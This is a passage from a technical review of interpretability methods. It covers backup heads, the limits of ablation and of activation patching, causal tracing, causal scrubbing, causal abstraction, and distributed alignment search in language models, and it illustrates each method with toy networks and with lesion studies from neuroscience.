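In GPT-2 small, the backup heads contribute even before the Name Movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured their direct contribution to the logit difference as 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal. Wang and colleagues found that, before the removal, two of the eight backup heads copied both names equally and two others favoured the wrong name, which would be odd for a dedicated reserve. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names on more general text with nothing removed. They suggest that several heads can perform the same function, and that the earliest one to perform it usually also signals that it has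 been done. A head can therefore contribute regularly on one kind of text and very little on another.

The increase from 0.57 to 1.68 also qualifies the idea that backup behaviour comes from heads ceasing to oppose the right answer, because the backups supported that answer on average from the start. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight as any component whose contribution rises as the earlier signal falls, so the term includes heads that already supported the right answer.

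A 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, using a single pair of prompts, shows how much a component's apparent importance can depend on the input. Each prompt lists four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango), repeats three of them, and leaves the model to supply the fourth. When the repeated fruits were peach, orange and grape, zeroing every attention head in layer 12 left 92.6% of the logit difference in favour of "Mango". When they were peach, mango and grape, the same ablation eliminated a preference of 10.72 logits for "Orange".

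The second prompt, which researchers call "corrupted", is an ordinary prompt with its own right answer. The model could answer the first prompt by repeating the original list in order, but doing that on the second would give the wrong fruit, which may be why layer 12 became necessary. One pair of prompts is not enough to confirm this, but a layer that looks redundant on one input may be necessary on a very similar one.

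### Overdetermination and non-transitivity

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these difficulties to defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. When one cause acts while another stands by, like Backup in the story of the poisoned drink, they call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

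Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because removing the first cause reveals the second. Under overdetermination, removing any one cause leaves the effect in place. Mueller imagines a component that predicts country names and receives input from two neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms. If every prompt in a dataset contains both kinds of term, either neuron may be enough on its own, and ablating one at a time will miss both, though more varied prompts would separate them.

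It is uncertain how often simultaneous overdetermination happens in language models, and Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each ablation still produces a measurable change. The risk of missing a component is greatest where a later component saturates, because the later component's output then hardly changes when it loses one of several inputs.

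Mueller also argues that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The toy network has the same structure at x = 2. B depends on A, and the output depends on B when A is 0, but y is 2 whether A is 0 or 2.

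When researchers trace a circuit backwards from the output one link at a time, as is common, two links can each pass their tests even though the first component doesn't affect the output through the second. According to Mueller, it is safe to infer that it does if the middle component lies on every path from the first to the last, and the first can make it take any of its values. The whole residual stream may form such a bottleneck, but a single neuron or head rarely will.

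Requiring every component to affect the output measurably can miss parts of the computation. Mueller revisited a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, in which a feature for "the next item" appeared in the fourth layer without any inputs. He searched for whatever affected that feature, regardless of its effect on the output, and found a chain from features for single numbers to features for lists of numbers to features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the sample of text. He recommends keeping some of these local links and treating each as a claim only about the two components it connects.

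### Removing components together

The direct remedy for redundancy is joint ablation, which removes several components at once. Biologists do the same with brain regions. For example, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose either region have only temporary difficulty, but animals that lose both have lasting deficits.

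There are too many combinations of components to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form 67 million sets, so the researchers could test completeness on only a sample.

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from a set S of components that researchers already know to be important. For every other component u, they compute

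growth = effect of removing u when S is missing − effect of removing u when S is present

In the toy network with x = 4 and S containing only A, removing B has no effect while A is present. When A is set to 0, removing B lowers y from 2 to 0, so B's growth is 2. D's growth is 0. For GPT-2 small, with the three Name Mover Heads as S, measuring growth for the other 141 heads takes 284 evaluations: two for each head and two shared by all of them.

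Gong and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind is necessary. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these measurements in the intact model can distinguish them. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Their method's figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

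Results elsewhere were weaker. In eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads, growth was positively correlated with how much each head actually compensated, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The method also needs a known S to start from, which researchers do not have when overdetermination has hidden all the causes. And researchers cannot use growth, or any other joint ablation, to distinguish a reserve from a part that was working all along, such as A₂ in the network where y is the larger of A₁ and A₂.

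Mueller suggests supplementing the ablation of active components by injecting high activations into inactive ones, which takes less compute. This would find both A₁ and A₂. But, like any stimulation experiment, it would also find B and D in the toy network, so it needs the matching condition.

Joint ablation can also mislead because a big drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have found the backup. Gong and colleagues point out that disrupting unrelated computation can hurt the task too, so they measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Removing heads selected only by the size of their effect after the Name Movers were gone disturbed those predictions about three times as much as removing heads selected by how much their effect grew.

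### Uninvolved parts that look essential

Removing a component can exaggerate its role. Suppose a network has A = x, U = x, G = 10 × ReLU(1 − U) and y = A + G. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, G is always 0, so y equals A, and U could take any value from 1 upwards without changing the output. But setting U to 0 raises G to 10, which adds 10 to every answer, for a mean squared error of 100. Setting A to 0 gives an error of only 9.67. Zero ablation would therefore rank U as about ten times as important as A, the component that computes the answer. Mean ablation, which sets U to 3, would show no effect.

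Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for cases where an ablation makes later components perform worse, but they did not study the effect. The best demonstration of it comes from neuroscience.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of temporarily silencing brain areas with those of permanently damaging them. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they temporarily silenced part of a rat's motor cortex with the drug muscimol, its performance collapsed. But rats with a permanent lesion of the motor cortex could still perform the task when tested five to ten days later, without any practice in between, so the collapse under muscimol does not prove that the motor cortex produces the movement. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious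 Links to Behavior*, the team discovered the discrepancy after accidentally damaging one rat's motor cortex during an injection.

Experiments on zebra finches show how this can happen. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area that controls the timing of the bird's song. After researchers destroyed Nif, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their song was normal. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song was as disordered as that of a bird without HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not cause the disorder.

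Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC activity dropped sharply, and its pattern during song changed. The song was back to normal by the second day, and by the third the HVC pattern differed from the original by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. Only four of the eleven birds lost more than 80% of Nif, but across birds, larger lesions caused larger changes in HVC. In a simulation, HVC neurons without input from Nif often failed to reach their firing threshold, so the song stopped early. Letting the neurons gradually adjust their thresholds restored the song.

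They conclude that Nif's role in adult song is permissive, not instructive. HVC needs input from Nif to function from moment to moment, but that input supplies no essential information about the song. They add that Nif's capacity to influence the song "is not exercised under normal conditions".

Nif is closer to the neuron that always outputs 5 than to U, which is uninvolved. Before the lesion, HVC was using input from Nif, so Nif plausibly did help produce the song, though not by determining its content. It would be a mistake to infer from the silencing experiment that Nif determines the song's content.

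### What carries over to artificial networks

Inactivating part of a brain is less precise than overwriting an activation in a neural network. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, warns that inactivation may spread to neighbouring tissue and exaggerate an area's role, or miss part of the area and understate its role. Overwriting an activation avoids both problems, so side effects can arise only through the network's own connections.

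Otchy and colleagues also relied on the birds' recovery over time, which has no equivalent in a trained network, because the weights stay fixed during testing and every run starts from the same state. An ablation is therefore always a sudden inactivation, and its side effects don't fade with repeated runs. Self-repair in a language model differs from the birds' recovery because it happens within a single run, without any adjustment of the network.

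Researchers could train the ablated network further and see whether it recovers, but recovery would be hard to interpret. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the same ambiguity for lesions, where recovery could mean either that the area was never directly involved or that another area has compensated for its loss. Otchy and colleagues could exclude relearning because their animals had not practised, but further training on the task is a form of practice, so relearning could not be excluded for the network.

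Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, is a closer substitute for the birds' recovery. HVC lost excitation, and its neurons appear to have adjusted to having less. Mean ablation avoids most of the equivalent loss in a network, because later components still receive the average signal. If zero ablation ruins a behaviour and mean ablation does not, the component is probably permissive for that behaviour, or uninvolved like U. This comparison can still fail when the component never takes its average value, or when a backup hides the effect of mean ablation.

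Compensation and breakage can also occur in the same run and partly cancel out. Gupta and colleagues' backup term is a net figure, so some heads may help while others do harm. In GPT-2 XL, even normalisation went from compensating to adding slightly to the harm once they had ablated more than about 140 heads. A modest drop in the logit difference could therefore come from removing a minor component, an important one with a good backup, or an uninvolved one whose absence causes some breakage.

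Recording the later components during the ablation can help separate these cases, as recording from HVC did for the birds. In the toy network, B would take values that never occur on the ordinary inputs, as would G in the network with U. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either holding the normalisation factor at its ordinary value or avoiding zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the factor fixed, their method's success at ranking backup heads above others rose from 94% to 98%, so normalisation had been making the backup heads harder to detect rather than creating them.

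## Copying activity from one input to another

Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it had when the same network processed another input. The replacement is always a value that the component takes on some input, which a zero or an average may not be. Researchers can also choose the two inputs so that they differ in only one respect.

### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although the second is also a normal prompt.

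1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of the components under study.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. All later components compute as usual from there.

The usual measure is how much of the clean behaviour the patch brings back:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

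Here LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If LD is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Researchers repeat the third step for every component they want to test.

Partial recovery can be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the corrupted run starts with a high score for the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that score and look like an improvement. In the example above, a patch that removed any preference between the two cities would have a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately.

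In the toy network, A = x, B = ReLU(2 − A), D = ReLU(A − 5) and y = A + B + 10D. The clean input is x = 4, which gives y = 4, and the corrupted input is x = 2, which gives y = 2. Copying A from the clean run into the corrupted run sets A to 4, leaves B and D at 0, and raises y to 4, a recovery of 1. B and D are 0 in both runs, so copying either one changes nothing. Patching therefore classifies all three components correctly. It works here because B, D and y depend on x only through A, so setting A to 4 puts the rest of the network in the same state as when x is 4.

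### What a pair of prompts can reveal

Patching a component has no effect if it has the same value on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to separate parts of a model's processing. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while pairing the first prompt with its Italian translation locates components that deal with the language. But if the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will miss whatever makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts require one. It will also miss a neuron that outputs 5 on every ordinary input, as will mean and resample ablation.

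The choice of pair made a large difference when Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They first changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching then detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, nearly all the versions of patching they tried detected all three. A head may seem irrelevant with one pair only because it doesn't process the difference between those two prompts.

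### Two directions

Copying clean activity into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted activity into a clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component's value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ both equal x, the clean input is 4 and the corrupted one is 2:

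| Output of the network | Denoising A₁ | Noising A₁ |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of A₁ and A₂ | y rises from 2 to 4 | y stays at 4 |
| The smaller of A₁ and A₂ | y stays at 2 | y falls from 4 to 2 |

Denoising can therefore find redundant components that ablation misses. It is a version of Craver and colleagues' stimulation experiment in which the imposed value automatically meets the matching condition. The recoveries of separate components don't have to add up to 1, since A₁ and A₂ each have a recovery of 1 in the first network.

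Denoising is poor at finding components that work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron does, because its value already includes what the head and the embeddings contributed.

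In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) restored circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small. Restoring three Name Mover Heads recovered 96% of the clean behaviour, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97%. The other ten heads could still be important despite the high recovery score from only three, because the restored values of the Name Mover Heads already include the results of earlier heads' work.

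### Interactions with the rest of the network

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the difference between the two directions to an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

- noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the component's corrupted value)
- denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with the component's clean value) − Y(corrupted)
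- interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

where Y is the output being measured. For A₁, the interaction is 0 − 2 = −2 when y is the larger of A₁ and A₂, and 2 − 0 = 2 when y is the smaller. For A in the toy network, both effects are 2 and the interaction is 0.

The interaction vanishes if the effects of the component and of its bypass simply add up. If the later computation is smooth, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most

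(change in the component) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

where the changes are between the clean and the corrupted run, and curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. Interactions can therefore grow as the two prompts become less alike. The network that outputs the larger of A₁ and A₂ is not smooth, but it follows the same pattern: with inputs 4 and 3, the interaction shrinks from −2 to −1.

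In GPT-2 small, patching in the two directions gave almost the same ranking of attention heads when the corrupted sentence only swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.92). When the corrupted sentence contained three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Which heads appear most important can therefore depend heavily on the direction of the patch.

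The differences between the noising and denoising results follow the heads' roles. One Name Mover Head had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.58 logits, but a noising effect of only 0.29. Its clean value is enough to support the right name, but other heads can do so when it is missing. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising effect, but most had almost no denoising effect, because their output is useless unless later heads also have the information they need.

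Groups of components can also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave all 144 heads their values from sentences with three names, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Changing only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered it by more, about 4.8. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit had its ordinary values, but subtracted 1.08 when the circuit's values came from the three-name sentences. Anyone who measured these heads only after disabling the circuit would conclude that they lower the logit difference, although they raise it when the circuit is working.

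Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. If noising and denoising agree, the component's effect depends little on which of the two prompts the rest of the network is processing. If they disagree, a single number for the component's importance is misleading. This problem is easy to miss in tests on small transformers compiled from known programs, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of the 129 they checked.

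### Natural values in unnatural combinations

During a patch, some components have values from one input and the rest have values from another, so the combination may be unnatural even when each value is natural. Suppose a network has A₁ = x, A₂ = x, E = ReLU(A₁ − A₂) and y = A₂ + E. On every ordinary input A₁ and A₂ are equal, so E is 0 and the output comes entirely from A₂. If a researcher copies A₁ from the run on x = 4 into the run on x = 2, A₁ is 4 while A₂ is still 2. E then rises to 2 and y rises to 4, which is the output on x = 4, so the patch has a perfect recovery of 1.

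The patch has activated a hidden pathway, but the score does not show this. A₂ + ReLU(A₁ − A₂) equals the larger of A₁ and A₂, so no patch of those two components can distinguish a network in which both contribute from one in which A₁ never does. Recording E can distinguish them, because E is 0 in every ordinary run and 2 in the patched one.

Researchers can avoid such mixtures by copying the whole residual stream at every position. The later layers then behave exactly as they did on the other prompt, so the state is natural, but the result is uninformative because the output is bound to change to the other prompt's output. Patching a single head or neuron is more informative and carries more risk. (A geometric proof in a later section shows that patching can leave the natural distribution even when every copied value is natural.)

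### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, an early and influential form of patching, uses a single prompt, run with and without noise. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise came from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored one internal state at a time to its uncorrupted value and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

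Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

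A noised embedding corresponds to no word, so the corrupted run may be unnatural even before patching. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, using 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. The peak in the MLPs' effects was two to five times higher with noise. They found a possible reason in GPT-2 small, where the Name Mover Heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name on ordinary sentences about Mary and John. Replacing a name swapped the names' roles but kept this pattern, while noise left the heads dividing their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads then recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

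Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they do not dismiss Meng and colleagues' results as illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. Still, they recommend replacement wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used noise much recently.

### Where a fact is traced and where an edit works

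Meng and colleagues also tested their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for the role of the middle layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success, and adding each fact's tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits worked about as well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

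A ceiling effect doesn't seem to fully explain why tracing added so little, although ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less of the variance in those tests, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

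Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. Information accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They think causal tracing answers a different question, and this explanation does not show that the method is wrong. It does undermine the use of successful edits as confirmation, because an edit shows only that a layer can determine the answer after its weights are changed, even if it contributed nothing before.

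### Causal scrubbing

Activation patching usually tests one component at a time. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests a whole hypothesis about how a network produces a behaviour. The hypothesis must specify which features of the input each component's contribution depends on. If two inputs share those features, the component's value on one should be interchangeable with its value on the other. Working backwards through the network, the researcher replaces each component's value with its value on a randomly chosen input that shares the relevant features. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still produce the behaviour.

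Suppose the hypothesis about the imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" is that the attention head only supplies the word "Nobel". Researchers could test this by copying in the head's output from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word. If the hypothesis is right, the neuron should still respond, because the copied output also supplies "Nobel".

In the toy network, suppose someone claims that the output depends only on whether x is at least 3. Inputs 3 and 4 are then equivalent, so when x is either of them, the researcher replaces A's value with its value on 3 or 4, chosen at random. When x = 2, A keeps its value. The output is always right when x = 2 and off by 1 half the time otherwise, for a mean squared error of 1/3. Drawing A's value at random from all three inputs gives an error of 4/3, so the claim accounts for only three quarters of what A contributes. Testing the claim that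 B and D are irrelevant produces no error, because both are 0 on every input the researcher could draw from.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, Chan and colleagues argue against zero and mean ablation because these methods tend to take the network further from its natural distribution. Even a mean can be a value that no input produces. For example, a component whose value is always 5 or −5 may have a mean of 0.

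Li and Janson objected that resampling inserts false information about the input. Causal scrubbing partly addresses this by drawing from inputs that share everything relevant according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the false information concerns only things that make no difference. A greater difficulty is that a scrubbed run can combine values from many different inputs. When the behaviour collapses, the hypothesis may be wrong, or it may be right about ordinary runs and the mixture may have activated something that is normally inactive.

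Passing the test is also weak evidence for a hypothesis that had little chance of failing. If the hypothesis is that A depends on the exact value of x, no two inputs count as equivalent, so there is nothing to resample and the hypothesis passes automatically.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers often want to know whether a network follows a particular algorithm, not just which components matter. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it to describe many methods in the same terms, including activation patching, causal tracing and causal scrubbing.

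*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from psychology. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. S₁ records whether the shapes match, S₂ records whether the faces match, and the answer is "yes" if S₁ equals S₂.

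To test whether a network works this way, researchers first align each variable with some of the network's components. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, S₁ corresponds to two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the shapes. The neurons have equal values exactly when the shapes match. Researchers then perform an interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to the algorithm and the network in parallel.

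Say the first input has matching shapes and matching faces, and the second has different shapes and different faces. The right answer to both is "yes". If we copy S₁ from the second input into the first, the algorithm compares "different" with "same" and answers "no". The network should also answer "no" when we copy the activity of the two neurons. This is a demanding test because neither input produces that answer by itself.

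Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. If the algorithm is "store x, then output it" and we align its stored variable with A in the toy network, the two agree on all nine pairs of ordinary inputs. If we align the variable with B instead, copying does not change the output, so they agree only on the three pairs in which both inputs are the same, and the accuracy is 33%. A score therefore has to be compared with what an irrelevant component would achieve, not with zero.

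According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. They allow researchers to redescribe the network's variables first, because a trained network may spread a variable over many neurons (the next section covers searches for such variables). Without limits on the redescription, however, the requirement rules out almost nothing. They discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task, given mild assumptions such as the network being large enough.

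One of their examples shows why this matters for identifying the ordinary computation. A circuit computes the final answer to the matching task in a single step from all four inputs. It also computes whether the shapes match but does not use the result. With a suitable redescription, it still counts as implementing the algorithm with S₁ and S₂.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this for a single, sharply defined behaviour, since researchers can use the redescription to control the circuit. They add that an explanation should also help to predict behaviour on new inputs, and that an algorithm is more likely to do so if its variables are native to the way the system works. The permissive standard is too weak for identifying which components take part in the ordinary computation, because it would count a comparison as part of that computation even though the circuit doesn't use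 it. The test is harder to pass by accident if researchers fix the alignment with particular components beforehand.

### The population of interventions

Accuracy and recovery scores both depend on which patches a researcher tries. Asiaee makes this explicit by writing every such score as an average,

score = E[s(X, I)]

where s is the result of a single test, X is an input drawn from a stated distribution of inputs, and I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution of interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the average disagreement, and recovery is an average over pairs of prompts and the components restored.

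Changing the second distribution can change whether the same explanation is judged faithful. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and compressed one of its layers from 512 neurons to 256. To test whether the compressed network was a faithful abstraction of the original, he replaced some neurons' values in both networks with their values on a second image, then compared the networks' answers. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of receiving its value from the second image, the networks agreed 98.4% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the same networks agreed 55.9% of the time.

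The choice of inputs for a patch can have an even greater effect. In the network where y = A₂ + ReLU(A₁ − A₂), a researcher might align A₁ with the stored variable in the algorithm "store x, then output it". Copying A₁ between two different inputs then gives the predicted output if the source input is higher, but not if it is lower. A researcher who copied only from higher inputs to lower ones would report 100% accuracy for A₁, even though it contributes nothing in any ordinary run.

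Once researchers have stated which inputs count as ordinary, a typical activation is one that often occurs on those inputs. The typical effect of patching a component also depends on which patches researchers choose to make. The network's ordinary computation involves no patching, so there is no ordinary distribution of patches to sample from. Drawing both inputs for a patch from the stated set is a reasonable choice, but researchers still have to decide how many components to patch at once and how different the two inputs should be.

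More tests make the average more precise but do not improve the choice. A researcher who fixes the number of tests in advance can estimate a score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence from 738 randomly drawn tests, according to one of Asiaee's formulas. He stresses that such guarantees do not show that the proposed abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

The average can also be high even if a small group of interventions always fails. Asiaee suggests testing suspected failures more often and weighting each result by its probability in the stated population divided by its probability in the sample. If a kind of patch makes up 1% of the population but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one tenth. Researchers can then study the failures in detail without distorting the average, and report both.

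## Searching for the direction that carries a variable

Patching one neuron or head at a time can miss a variable that a network spreads over several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1:

- H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
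- H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- the answer is "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8

The network gives the correct output on all four inputs. An obvious algorithm for the task stores p and q separately and combines them, so a researcher might align H₁ with the stored p. If that alignment is correct, copying H₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should produce "true", because both stored values would be 1. But H₁ + H₂ is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

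The algorithm still describes the network well. The weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of the two. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, one new axis equals p and the other equals q, so each variable has its own direction even though neither has its own neuron. Copying along the p axis gives "true".

### Distributed alignment search

In a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it by training. A single intervention works like this:

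1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and record the activation vector h at one layer for each.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network continue its run on the base input.

As a formula,

h_new = R⁻¹(keep(R h_base) + take(R h_source))

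where "take" sets every coordinate to zero except the chosen k, and "keep" sets only those k to zero. When k is 1, the swap reduces to

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

where v is a vector of length 1 and v·h is the coordinate of h along v.

The hypothesised algorithm determines what the output should be after each swap. The training loss (cross-entropy) is high when the network gives that output a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce it while the network's own weights stay fixed. DAS then reports the interchange intervention accuracy over these swaps. Researchers have to choose k in advance, but Boundless DAS, a variant that *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns k along with the rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models keep track of pronouns.

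Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the matching task from the previous section, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer, DAS found separate sets of directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an accuracy of up to 100%. Alignments with whole neurons reached at most 73%, and guessing gives 50%. (These are the best of three runs, scored on the training data.)

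Their second experiment shows that a direction can get a perfect score for a variable the model isn't storing. They used a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation split these directions into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so the model was storing the two words at that point rather than the relation between them. The same kind of test on the matching network did no better than chance, which suggests that this network had computed whether the pair matched.

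### An intervention chosen because it works

In most experiments in earlier sections, researchers chose a component and a replacement value, then observed the effect on the output. DAS instead searches for an intervention that produces the predicted output. Because the search optimizes for a high score, a high score supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the search would have failed if the hypothesis were false.

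Testing on new inputs can reveal a rotation that has memorised its training examples, but not one that reliably produces the right output through a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks, which performed the matching task at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. The result also shows that DAS can exploit random structure when the hidden layer is large enough.

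### A direction that carries the variable only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a search can go wrong even in a trained network. Their example has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant. The third carries x from the input to the output.

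Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v be the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v, or (2, 2, 0), to the base state.

| Direction patched | Patched state | y |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
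| v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing, but patching their sum, the direction v, changes the output exactly as patching h₃ does. Patching v uses the variation in the disconnected neuron h₁ to change the dormant neuron h₂, which affects the output. A search that considers only the output cannot distinguish h₃ from v, even though patching v gives h₂ the value 2, which it never has in an ordinary run.

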